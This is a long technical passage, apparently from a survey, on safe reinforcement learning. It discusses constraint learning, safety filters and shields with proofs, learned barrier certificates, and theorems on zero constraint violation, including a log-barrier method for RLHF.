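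Faults in one agent can also endanger others. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies teams in which an attacker corrupts the observations of some agents. It compares a new attack with four existing ones, including the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks. An agent with accurate sensors may still collide if a teammate no longer behaves as it did in training.

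### Length of operation

Rare failures become likely over a long enough period, even if nothing else changes. If a policy's failure probability is at the upper bound from a failure-free test of 10,000 episodes, the chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 is 95%.

A robot in continuous operation is also not reset at regular intervals, as it is after every benchmark episode. It may drift into a state it would never reach in 1,000 steps, and its battery and tyres wear down. Tangri and Calliess list both problems as limits of Dejavu, whose guarantee assumes independent episodes, a fixed distribution of starting states and unchanging dynamics.

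Repeated updates add the risk of eventually approving an unsafe policy. If a developer tests each new policy with a 5% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe one, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 20 independent tests can reach 64%. Dejavu instead divides one error allowance among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of the allowance, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, so the total never exceeds the allowance. In the experiments, the allowance was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the chance that the original policy was unsafe.

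### When the constraint is wrong

All these tests assume that the cost function correctly identifies harm. In a benchmark, this function is a few lines of code. The velocity tasks assign a cost only when a robot exceeds a speed limit, so a humanoid that falls over while moving below the limit has a cost of zero. A robot can therefore have zero cost and still be unsafe if the function omits a harm that matters.

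In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues argue that people cannot write complete safety rules by hand for messy, open-ended environments. Their agents learned what is dangerous in one set of tasks and used this knowledge in new ones, which led to far fewer falls and dropped objects. Other researchers try to infer the constraint from demonstrations by experts who already respect it. One obstacle is that no public collection of human demonstrations exists for Safety Gymnasium, according to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026).

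*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026; not the Zhang who researched multiplier networks) presents a recent method of this kind, CF-KKT. It needs a known reward function and recordings of experts who never break the constraint. The algorithm first learns from these recordings to predict the effects of actions. It then makes random changes to an expert's actions and simulates the result. If the changed actions would earn more reward, it treats them as forbidden, because an optimal expert would otherwise have chosen them. A neural network learns to separate these forbidden situations from the expert's own.

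The reasoning is valid if the expert's behaviour is the best possible and the predictions are exact. If the expert overlooked a better route, the method will wrongly treat that route as forbidden.

The researchers knew the true constraint but used it only to score the results. They first ran tests in four mazes with obstacles of different shapes, where a planner used the learned constraint to find a route from each of 20 starting points. The table gives the percentage of time steps that broke the true constraint. ICSDICE is an earlier method that also learns from recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour.

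| Maze | Planner with the true constraint | CF-KKT | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 4.2% | 17.4% |
| Wide | 3.2% | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Disk | 0.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

The planner violated the constraint in three mazes even when it was given the exact constraint, because the controller cut corners while following the route. On Disk, the planner had no violations when given the exact constraint, so CF-KKT's 8.0% violation rate there comes from errors in the learned constraint.

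Zhang and colleagues also tested simulated robots over ten seeds. CF-KKT's policies broke the true constraint in an average of 2.8 out of 1,000 steps on one Ant task, 15.3 on another and 17.6 on a Hopper task, compared with 87.5, 82.3 and 110.6 for ICSDICE. This is a large improvement, but all three CF-KKT averages are above zero. They are also below the usual cost limit of 25, so these policies would pass as safe under that limit.

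A simpler experiment shows how a policy could have a perfect record under the wrong constraint. The true rule was that a robot's position must not fall below −3. On the second Ant task, ICSDICE placed the boundary at −3.99. A policy that always stayed within this boundary would have zero recorded violations, yet it could go almost a full unit into the forbidden area. A related method by Zhang and colleagues, which was also given the general form of the rule, put the boundary at −2.05. This error is on the safe side and would only restrict the robot's movement somewhat.

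### The case for benchmarks

The researchers could measure CF-KKT's error against the hidden constraint only because they had written that constraint themselves. Benchmarks also let researchers change one condition at a time. Liu and colleagues used the same trained networks and environment random seeds for every attack, so differences in cost were due to the attacks. On a real road, the weather and traffic would have changed between trials.

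Failures in simulation are also harmless. Tangri and Calliess could measure the true cost of every policy that CPO deployed, including the unsafe ones, without running an unsafe policy on real equipment. When a method breaks its constraint in a simulator, researchers can find the fault before anyone gets hurt, and others can repeat the test with the same code.

Simulators are also fast enough to collect the large samples that strong statistical claims require. In one study, As and colleagues trained policies for 200 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics card. At that speed, it would take about 15 hours to run the 3 million episodes needed to show that a policy fails in fewer than one in a million episodes.

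## Safety filters and verification that come with a proof

A policy that has completed 3 million episodes without a violation could still fail in the next one. A proof can rule out failure in every episode, but only within a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings. The model specifies the possible starting states, the effect of each action and the largest disturbance that can occur. The proof covers every combination of these, so it requires no test episodes or confidence level.

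In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022, revised 2023), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues set out the general argument and survey the methods that use it. They judged that 47 of the 620 papers their search returned offered hard guarantees both during and after training.

### The argument

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by up to 5 m/s². The safe set contains every state that meets the safety requirement, which here means every state in which the car has not reached the wall. A car 9 metres from the wall at 10 m/s is in the safe set, but it needs 10 metres to stop, so braking can't prevent a crash.

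The filter therefore works with a smaller set of verified states. In this example, a state is verified if the distance D to the wall is at least the stopping distance at speed v:

D ≥ v²/10

An action is verified if it is certain to lead to another verified state, whatever disturbances the model allows. The proof is then an induction:

- The car starts in a verified state.
- It takes only verified actions, so it is in a verified state after every step.
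- Every verified state offers at least one verified action, so the car never runs out of them.

The last condition is usually the hardest to establish. It holds here because full braking shortens the stopping distance by exactly as much as the car moves forward. A car with 2 metres to spare when it starts braking still has 2 metres to spare when it stops.

Suppose the filter checks an action every 0.1 seconds. The car is 12 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, and the policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². After that step, the car would be 10.99 metres away and need 10.40 metres to stop, so the filter allows the action. If the policy proposes the same action again, the car would be 9.96 metres away and need 10.82 metres to stop, so the filter blocks it.

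The argument does not depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so it covers untrained policies as well as finished ones.

A filter may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. Developers can therefore use a model simpler than the real system, as long as it includes everything the real system can do. Krasowski and colleagues call such a model conformant.

Some filters verify an action by predicting what would happen if the car took it and then followed a backup plan. The prediction has to end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still before the wall. At 10 m/s the car takes 2 seconds to stop, so the prediction has to cover all of that time. Checking only the next second would wrongly pass the car that is 9 metres away, because it can brake for a full second without touching the wall but hits it soon afterwards. If the filter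 later finds no new plan that it can verify, it carries out the rest of the previous one.

### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

When the filter blocks the second acceleration, the car is 10.99 metres from the wall at 10.2 m/s. Braking at any rate between about 2.1 and 5 m/s² would keep it in a verified state. Krasowski and colleagues classify provably safe methods by how they choose among such actions.

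Action replacement swaps the proposed action for a verified one, which need not be similar. A fail-safe version would brake at the full 5 m/s², while a random version would pick a braking rate between 2.1 and 5 m/s².

Action projection chooses the verified action closest to the one the policy proposed, which here is braking at 2.1 m/s². ISSA, the filter used to train S-3PO, also looks for the closest permitted action. Projection leaves the car with no distance to spare, so full braking is the only verified action at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues saw this effect in experiments, where a few corrections in a row could leave the agent with very little choice.

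Action masking removes unverified actions before the policy chooses. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the filter rules out the first, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. MC-CPO, the tutoring method, enforces its prerequisite rule this way.

Masking is harder when actions can take any value in a range. Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling the full range of actions to fit the verified range. This requires both ranges to have the same centre and, if there are several controls, both ranges to be simple boxes. The car's ranges have different centres. If its actions run from braking at 5 m/s² to accelerating at 2 m/s², the centre is braking at 1.5 m/s², which is outside the verified range.

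When the filter replaces or projects an action, the developer also has to decide what the agent should learn from the correction. The learner can record either the action it proposed or the one the filter substituted, and it can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. These choices affect how well the agent learns but not the proof, because the filter still checks every action.

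### Tests on a pendulum and a quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated control tasks. In one, the agent has to balance an inverted pendulum, which has two state variables. In the other, it has to hold a quadrotor, which has six, at a fixed point in a vertical plane despite random disturbances.

The experiments used five learning algorithms: TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with a fixed list of actions. Each ran with ten seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. All the filters used the same set of verified states, so differences between them come from how they correct or restrict actions.

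None of the provably safe methods had a violation during training or in 30 test episodes afterwards. Without a filter, the average violation score on the quadrotor was 0.94 for continuous PPO, 0.95 for TD3 and 0.96 for SAC. The paper does not define the score, but it is probably the share of time steps with a violation, because scoring each episode as 0 or 1 would give a standard deviation of about 0.24 for an average of 0.94, and the paper lists 0.01.

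The table gives the average reward on the quadrotor for three of the learners, without a penalty for interventions. Values closer to zero are better.

| Learner | No filter | Random replacement | Fail-safe replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| PPO, fixed list of actions | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

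Every filter greatly increased reward for continuous PPO and TD3, probably because a quadrotor that leaves the safe region also moves away from the point where it earns reward. Staying safe and completing the task therefore require nearly the same behaviour. In a navigation task, the quickest route may pass close to a hazard, so these results do not show that filters would increase reward there too.

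Replacement did best on average across the five learners, but the ranking depends on the learner. Masking had the highest reward with TD3 and the lowest reward of any filter with continuous PPO. PPO with a fixed list of actions did slightly better without a filter than with any filter in the table.

Penalizing interventions usually helped. With continuous PPO and random replacement, the penalty raised the average reward from −0.39 to −0.28 and cut the share of steps at which the filter intervened from 23% to 10%. When the learner instead recorded the executed action, the average reward was −0.43 and the filter intervened at 86% of steps. Krasowski and colleagues point out that PPO assumes its training data come from its own policy, which is not true if the learner records actions chosen by the filter.

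Some successful runs also relied heavily on the filter. With SAC and projection, it changed the action at 52% of steps, compared with 5% for random replacement.

### Whether a filter has to cost reward

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* addresses the concern that a filter limits what an agent can achieve. The paper considers a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. This filter never blocks an action that a completely safe policy could use, so the best safe policy is still available to the agent.

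By the theorem, if a policy's return is within ε of the highest possible in the filtered environment, then that policy combined with the same filter has a return within ε of the best safe policy's. Standard convergence results for learning algorithms also apply in the filtered environment. The theorem holds if every episode starts in the safe set and the dynamics and filter don't change over time.

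A perfect filter is hard to obtain. A filter based on a smaller verified set may block the best safe route, and the theorem does not limit how much reward the agent then loses. The theorem also covers only the end of learning, so an agent may still learn more slowly with a filter than without one.

### What an observed zero adds

PPO with a fixed list of actions had a violation score of 0.00 in the quadrotor test both with and without a filter. Without a filter, the evidence for safety is only statistical. Even if the 30 episodes were independent and none contained a violation, the policy could still fail in up to 9.5% of episodes, at 95% confidence. Krasowski and colleagues report that the unfiltered learners kept violating constraints during training even after converging.

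When a filter comes with a proof, the theorem already implies zero violations, so the test checks whether the program does what the theorem describes and whether the system behaves as modeled. A single violation would show that at least one of these conditions is false.

Programming and rounding errors are a real possibility. Krasowski and colleagues warn that small numerical errors can lead to unsafe actions, and they found that such errors sometimes prevented the projection method from solving its optimisation problem. Projection is especially vulnerable to these errors because it often chooses an action at the edge of the verified range. If a car needs to brake at 2.1 m/s² and rounding reduces this to 2.09, the next state may no longer be verified.

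The training runs tested the code thoroughly. Across five learners and ten seeds, a single type of filter had to handle 10 million steps on the quadrotor, including many poor actions proposed by untrained policies. But the runs were a much weaker test of the model, because the simulated disturbances came from the same range that the verification assumed, −0.1 to 0.1. No disturbance in the experiment could have broken that assumption, whereas a gust of wind on a real quadrotor might.

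### When the brakes are weaker than the model assumes

Suppose the car is 10 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. The filter assumes that the brakes can slow the car by 5 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of exactly 10 metres, so it approves the state and applies full braking. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the speed at the wall is

√(10² − 2 × 4 × 10) = √20 ≈ 4.5 m/s

The proof correctly shows that a car that brakes at 5 m/s² will stop in time, but this car cannot brake that hard and would have needed 12.5 metres to stop.

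Checking again at every step does not help. After one second, the model predicts a speed of 5 m/s and a distance of 2.5 metres from the wall, but the car is moving at 6 m/s and is 2 metres away. It is already braking as hard as it can. Even if its brakes were as strong as the model assumes, it would need 3.6 metres to stop, so no action passes the check.

The designer could instead assume braking of 4 m/s² and require 12.5 metres. The proof would then cover both roads, but the car would have to slow down earlier than necessary on the dry one. The filter becomes stricter as the designer allows for worse conditions. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly cautious filter could leave a vehicle standing at the side of the road forever.

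If the proof and the program are correct, then

P(violation in an episode) ≤ P(an assumption fails in that episode)

The right-hand side depends on the real world, so it still needs evidence. Krasowski and colleagues describe conformance checking, which can ensure that a model includes all the behaviour recorded from a real system, but those recordings may not include the worst conditions. If 100 independent brake tests all reach 5 m/s², the probability of weaker braking next time could still be as high as 3%.

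A system can also check its model while it operates. One method in the survey, by Fulton and Platzer, compares each change of state with the model's prediction. The first time the driver slows down, well before the wall, this check could reveal that the car's brakes deliver only 80% of the requested deceleration. The check would come too late if the driver first braked at the last moment verified as safe.

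The proof also requires that the sensors give the state to within a stated error and that disturbances have a known maximum. Krasowski and colleagues note that hard guarantees are generally impossible if disturbances can be arbitrarily large, as they can under a normal distribution.

A proof's safety requirement may leave out some collisions. Many proofs for vehicles establish only "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count unavoidable violations caused by others. Under such a definition, the collisions in which simulated traffic ran into SSAC's stationary car might not count as violations.

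### Shields that allow a small risk

If every action carries some risk, a filter that demands complete safety has nothing to approve. A robot on a slippery floor may sometimes slide in the wrong direction whatever it does. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead require that

P(the agent ever reaches an unsafe state) ≤ p

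This probability covers the whole episode, however long it lasts. It is neither a limit on the risk of each action nor a confidence level. An agent that takes a 1% risk at each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of reaching an unsafe state, so a 1% limit per action is much weaker than a 1% limit per episode.

The method first calculates β(s), the lowest possible probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s. For unsafe states, β is 1. For all others, it satisfies

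β(s) = the minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′|s, a)·β(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The usual way to solve this equation starts from low values and raises them step by step, so stopping early would understate the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a version that gives an upper bound instead.

The agent then carries a risk allowance q, which starts at p and forms part of its state. Whenever it acts, it assigns an allowance to each possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these allowances must not exceed q, and no state may receive less than its own β. Suppose q is 0.05 and an action leads to one state with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The agent could assign them allowances of 0.01 and 0.41, since 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05.

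The average allowance therefore never rises above p. An unsafe state requires an allowance of 1, so if the chance of reaching one were greater than p, unsafe states alone would push the average above p. The chance is thus at most p for any policy that follows the shield's rules, including policies the agent tries during training.

Sauté RL also adds a remaining budget to the state, but its budget is an amount of cost. Here the budget is a probability, and the agent can decide how to divide it among the possible outcomes.

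Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combined the shield with PPO and tested it on a media-streaming task, four small grid worlds and a version of Pacman, with p between 0.001 and 0.05. They report that the agent met its safety bound throughout training in every environment. In the four grid worlds, it earned almost the maximum reward. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a high reward in every environment.

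The paper says the method can incur "exactly zero" constraint violations, provided that a safe policy is available for the initial calculation of β. The constraint here is the bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, so the agent may still reach one. In one grid world, the agent trained for 25,000 steps in episodes of at most 100 steps, with p = 0.05. That is at least 250 episodes, and the bound would allow an average of 12 or 13 of them to end at a bomb. With p = 0, the method is almost the same as an earlier shield that permits no risk.

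The guarantee requires a finite list of states and known probabilities for every move that affects safety. Wagner and colleagues say that shielding in general typically needs accurate models and can require a lot of computation. The largest test, Pacman, had just over 100,000 states with the coins left out because they do not affect safety. A robot with ten state variables, each divided into only ten intervals, has 10 billion states.

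Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that the agent could learn a cautious estimate of the unknown probabilities and keep improving it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pursues the idea of a learned model. Other recent papers on shields include *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026).

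Not every "probabilistic shield" limits the risk over a whole episode. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses the term for a shield that accounts for noisy sensors and gives each action a probability of being safe, instead of accepting or rejecting it.

### Verifying a learned certificate

The car's verified states have a simple formula, but those of most robots do not. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, an established technique, calculates them numerically, but according to Krasowski and colleagues it becomes infeasible with more than four state variables. Many researchers therefore train a neural network to represent the set of verified states.

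The network usually takes the form of a control barrier function h, which, like the one in CRABS, must be negative in every unsafe state. For a system of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, with state x and action u, every state with h(x) ≥ 0 must also satisfy

∇h(x)·f(x) + max_u [∇h(x)·g(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first two terms give the highest rate of change in h that any available action can achieve, which is negative if every action lowers h. The function α is zero at zero and increases with h, so h may fall while the system is well inside the set. At the edge, where h is zero, at least one action must keep h from falling.

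For the car, h = D − v²/10 is a valid certificate if the brakes can manage 5 m/s². When the car brakes at a rate b, h changes at the rate −v + vb/5, which is zero at b = 5. If the brakes can manage only 4 m/s², the best possible rate is −0.2v, so h falls below zero from the edge, where h = 0. The condition then fails, and h is not a valid certificate for that car.

Training a network to meet the condition gives only a candidate barrier function. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check whether the candidate is valid in every state. Earlier methods often searched for a counterexample with a solver that handles the exact nonlinear formulas, which becomes very slow for large networks.

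Their method divides the state space into small regions. In each region, it calculates linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output, the network's gradient and the system's dynamics. It combines these into a lower bound on the left-hand side of the condition. If that bound is at least zero, the condition holds at every point in the region, including points nobody tested. If not, the method splits the region into smaller ones, where the bounds are tighter, and repeats the calculation.

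A certificate that fails the check may still be correct, because the bounds may be too loose. Vertovec and colleagues report that their method can verify larger networks than the leading solver-based methods. They identify network size and the number of state variables as the two main obstacles to verification. Longer episodes do not make this kind of certificate harder to verify, because a condition that holds at every moment covers any length of time.

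A valid barrier function shows that a safe action exists in each state, but not that the trained policy will choose it. The developer can use the function in a filter that corrects the policy's actions. To certify the policy without a filter, the verifier has to replace the maximum over actions with the action the policy takes, and then has to bound two networks instead of one.

### Checking everywhere and checking samples

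Some researchers check a learned certificate only at sampled states. If the condition holds at a million states drawn at random, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that it fails in less than 0.0003% of states. But the induction requires the condition to hold in every verified state. If it fails in even one small region, the system may leave the verified set there, and the proof no longer applies.

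Training for reward also makes the policy visit some states more often than others. If the faulty region were a narrow gap between two hazards on the fastest route to the goal, the agent would pass through it repeatedly.

Samples can support a proof if the developer knows how quickly the left-hand side of the condition can change between them. Suppose the left-hand side is at least 0.1 at a sampled state and changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, measured by the largest change in any one variable. The condition then holds at every state within 0.01 of the sample. If each variable runs from 0 to 1, 50 samples cover one variable, but a system with six variables, like the quadrotor, needs 50⁶, or about 16 billion.

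## Theorems that promise zero violation while learning

The proofs for safety filters start from a model of the robot and its surroundings. Learning theorists study a harder problem, in which the agent has to learn the effects and costs of its actions by acting. Some of their theorems still guarantee zero constraint violation, but the constraint is a limit on expected cost. This is the most lenient meaning of zero violation, and it does not rule out unsafe steps.

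### Regret and cumulative violation

Suppose an agent learns for T episodes and follows policy π_t in episode t. Its regret is the total expected reward it gives up compared with π*, the best policy within the cost limit:

regret = [J_r(π*) − J_r(π₁)] + … + [J_r(π*) − J_r(π_T)]

Theorems usually bound how fast regret grows with the number of episodes, T. If regret is at most proportional to √T, the average per episode is at most proportional to 1/√T, so running four times as many episodes halves the bound on the average.

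Cumulative violation is the total excess cost over the same episodes, but papers add it up in two ways:

signed sum = [J_c(π₁) − d] + … + [J_c(π_T) − d]

sum of positive parts = max(0, J_c(π₁) − d) + … + max(0, J_c(π_T) − d)

Suppose the cost limit is 25, and the agent follows a policy with an expected cost of 30 in the first episode and one with an expected cost of 20 in the second. The signed violations sum to 5 − 5 = 0, because the safe episode cancels the unsafe one. The positive parts sum to 5 + 0 = 5.

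Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that an agent could alternate forever between a policy that violates the constraint and one that satisfies it by the same margin. Its signed sum of violations would be zero, even though it would be unsafe in every second episode and the extra caution in the other episodes would not undo the harm.

Lagrangian methods can behave similarly because their penalty tends to oscillate. Standard theorems for these methods show that the average over all policies converges to a good solution, but the individual policies may keep oscillating around it.

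### Leaving a margin for error

In many proofs of zero violation, the learner aims below the true limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and the learner's estimate of expected cost is wrong by at most 2. If it accepts only policies with an estimated cost of 23 or less, every accepted policy has a true expected cost of at most 25. EVO's bound relies on a similar margin. As the learner collects data, its estimates improve and the margin can shrink.

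*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) adds a margin to a primal-dual method, a kind of Lagrangian method. The original constraint requires an expected safety score of at least 0. The method raises this minimum to κ, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. The stricter requirement lowers the best achievable reward by at most κ/φ, where φ is the amount by which some policy can exceed the original requirement.

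Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples the algorithm needs to come within ε of the best reward grows as 1/ε². For the best earlier method with zero violation, it grew as 1/ε⁵. At ε = 0.1, these expressions are 100 and 100,000, before multiplying by factors such as the number of states.

However, Bai and colleagues' theorem covers only the policy that the algorithm returns at the end. During training, the algorithm queries a simulator that gives the next state for any state and action, and it deliberately gives every action, including dangerous ones, some chance of being sampled in every state. The guarantee for the final policy also holds only on average over training runs, so a policy that violates the constraint in one run can still be cancelled out by policies from other runs that meet it comfortably.

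The method was tested on a simulated queue with room for five customers and two constraints. Averaged over 200 simulations, the constraint values were above zero with the margin, and reward was similar with and without it. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (2022) uses a margin in the same way and proves zero violation once the number of iterations is reasonably large.

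### Starting from a known safe policy

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives a much stronger guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policies in all T episodes have expected costs within the limit. The positive parts of the violations therefore sum to zero, so the result does not rely on safe episodes cancelling out unsafe ones.

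To achieve this, the learner must start with a policy π₀ whose expected cost c₀ is strictly below the limit. The main version also requires c₀ to be known, but an extension removes this requirement.

The algorithm counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state and uses the results to estimate costs, rewards and the probabilities of the next states. It then raises every cost estimate by an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, so an action with 100 visits gets ten times the increase of one with 10,000. The higher cost estimates keep the agent away from actions that might be dangerous. The algorithm also raises the reward estimates, which encourages the agent to try unfamiliar actions.

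The agent follows π₀ until the raised estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and d, which is 15 if c₀ is 5 and d is 25. Policies similar to π₀ then also have raised estimates within the limit. From then on, the algorithm picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among all those whose raised cost estimate is at most d. The true cost can exceed the raised estimate only if the data are unusually misleading, and the probability that this ever happens during the run is at most δ.

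For S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the regret is at most proportional to

H³·√(S³·A·T)/(d − c₀)

ignoring logarithms and a term that hardly grows with T. Liu and colleagues also bound the number of episodes that the agent spends on π₀. In a tiny problem with five states, five actions, five steps and a gap d − c₀ of 1, the main expression in that bound is about 390,000 episodes, before constants and logarithms. The agent may need far fewer in practice, since this is an upper bound.

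A second algorithm requires only a known cost c₀ below d that some policy achieves, not the policy itself. Its margin shrinks roughly as 1/√t, where t is the episode number. Liu and colleagues prove that cumulative violation then stays below a constant, however long the agent learns.

This second result uses the signed sum, replacing a negative total with zero. An agent that alternates between costs of 30 and 20 forever would meet such a bound, because its running total never exceeds 5. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm violates the constraint in its initial episodes, but the theorem alone does not rule out later violations.

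### Regret without cancellation

Müller and colleagues accept that a learner without prior knowledge cannot avoid every violation, so they aim for a sum of positive parts that grows more slowly than T. The average violation per episode then tends to zero.

Their method damps the swings of a Lagrangian learner. It adds a bonus for randomness in the policy and a term that discourages large multipliers. The multiplier update becomes

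λ_{t+1} = (1 − ητ)·λ_t + η·(estimated cost − d)

with the result kept between zero and a maximum. Here η is the learning rate and τ the strength of the damping. The factor 1 − ητ shrinks the old multiplier at every update, so past costs gradually lose their influence. Damping also shifts the solution slightly away from the true optimum, so the theorem uses a smaller τ when the run is longer.

With probability at least 1 − δ, regret and cumulative violation, both sums of positive parts, grow no faster than T^0.93, again ignoring logarithms. The bound on average violation shrinks as T^−0.07, so halving it takes roughly 20,000 times as many episodes. It still implies that the share of episodes with a violation above any fixed size tends to zero, which a bound on a signed sum would not imply.

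Other algorithms achieve faster rates without cancellation. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) proves a rate of √T for both regret and violation, but according to the 2024 paper, its algorithm lacks the desired computational efficiency. Linear programming methods also achieve √T.

In a simulation with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the standard Lagrangian method kept violating the constraint, while the damped version's oscillations died down. Changing the standard method's learning rate changed how fast it oscillated but did not make the oscillations smaller. The damped method did better on the sum of positive parts but worse on the signed sum. The results are averages over five runs. Müller and colleagues chose the settings by experiment because the theorem's values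 would have needed many episodes to show a benefit.

### Violations only at the start

In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) study agents that must balance several goals, such as efficiency and energy use. (This is a different Li from the *Safe Score Matching* researcher.) They count only the positive part of each policy's violation, so a safe episode cannot cancel an unsafe one.

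If the learner knows a strictly safe policy and its costs, then with probability at least 1 − δ every policy it executes has zero violation. If it knows neither, it begins with an estimation phase of t_s episodes, after which violation is zero. Total violation is then at most H·t_s for a constraint on the cost of a whole episode. The bound on t_s does not depend on T, so a longer run does not allow more violation. These guarantees also hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

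This improves on the bounded result from 2021, but "every executed policy" has a special meaning here. When a candidate policy might exceed the limit, the algorithm makes a random choice at the start of the episode. It follows the known safe policy with probability

ψ = (U − d)/(U − c₀)

and the candidate otherwise, where U is an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost. If U is 40, the limit is 25 and the safe policy costs 5, ψ is about 43%. The average cost is at most 0.43 × 5 + 0.57 × 40, or about 25. The theorem treats the random choice as part of the policy and counts no violation, although in 57% of such episodes the agent follows a candidate whose expected cost may be as high as 40.

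The estimation phase also relies on averaging. One part of the algorithm chooses policies to reduce a weighted sum of the constraint costs, while another gives more weight to the constraints closest to being broken. The phase ends once the accumulated margin below every limit is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. The resulting "safe policy" is a random choice among all the policies the agent tried in this phase. Their average cost is below the limit, but some may be well above it, and the agent can follow one of those again later. This definition still allows low-cost policies in the random choice to offset high-cost ones, even though it doesn't allow offsetting between episodes.

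### Log barriers in learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that keeps every policy within its harmlessness constraints throughout this training. The guarantee also covers the slightly altered copies of the policy that the algorithm runs to find which changes help.

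The constraints require expected harmlessness scores above set thresholds. Let m_i be the margin by which the policy clears threshold i. The algorithm maximises

J_r(π) + η·(log m₁ + log m₂ + …)

where J_r(π) is now the expected helpfulness and η is a small positive weight. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, which creates a barrier at the edge of the permitted region. The resulting push away from the edge is proportional to 1/m_i, so it is ten times as strong at a margin of 0.05 as at 0.5 if other things are equal.

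A large step could still cross the barrier. To prevent this, the algorithm estimates each margin from human judgments, subtracts an allowance for error, and limits the step so that no margin falls by more than half. The proof shows that the barrier then keeps every margin above a fixed positive level. If the estimates in each update are accurate with probability at least 1 − δ, the guarantee holds for T updates with probability at least 1 − Tδ.

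The constraint applies to an expected value, so a policy that satisfies it may still give some harmful responses. The theorem requires a known starting policy with a positive margin and known limits on how sharply the policy can change with its parameters. Whenever some margins are small, there must also be a direction of parameter change that increases all of those margins at once.

Chen and colleagues compared their log-barrier method with a primal-dual method on an artificial problem with six states, three actions and three constraints. The primal-dual policy violated a constraint at 66.6% of updates when the judgments had little noise and at 68.9% when they had more. The log-barrier method had no violations over ten seeds, but it earned less reward.

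They also trained an eight-parameter adapter for the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, keeping the model's own weights fixed. By the estimated margins, 43.5% of the rival method's policies were in violation, while none of the log-barrier policies were over three seeds. The log-barrier method raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the rival method.

The judgments came from simulated evaluators. Assuming one harmlessness constraint, the published settings imply about 157 million judgments in a run of 300 updates, far more than anyone could collect from people. In theory, the number of judgments needed to get within about ε of the best helpfulness grows as ε⁻⁸ + n⁵·ε⁻⁷, where n is the number of parameters. With eight parameters and ε = 0.1, this is over 300 billion, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

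### Why these proofs exclude a limit of zero

Most of these theorems rely on Slater's condition, which requires that some policy have a cost strictly below the limit. The gap between that cost and the limit leaves room for estimation errors and for the exploration that corrects them. The condition fails when the limit is zero, because no policy can have a cost below zero.

The table shows how the assumption appears in each paper. Where a paper describes safety as a score to keep high, banning all unsafe steps requires the highest possible score, which no policy can exceed.

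| Paper | Constraint | Strict safety assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Expected safety score of at least 0 | Some policy scores at least φ, with φ > 0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Expected cost of at most d, with d > 0 | Some policy has a cost c₀ < d |
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | Expected safety score at or above a threshold | Some policy exceeds the threshold by a positive gap |
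| Li and colleagues | Expected cost of at most d | Some policy has a cost c₀ < d |
| Chen and colleagues | Expected harmlessness score at or above a threshold | The known starting policy exceeds the threshold |

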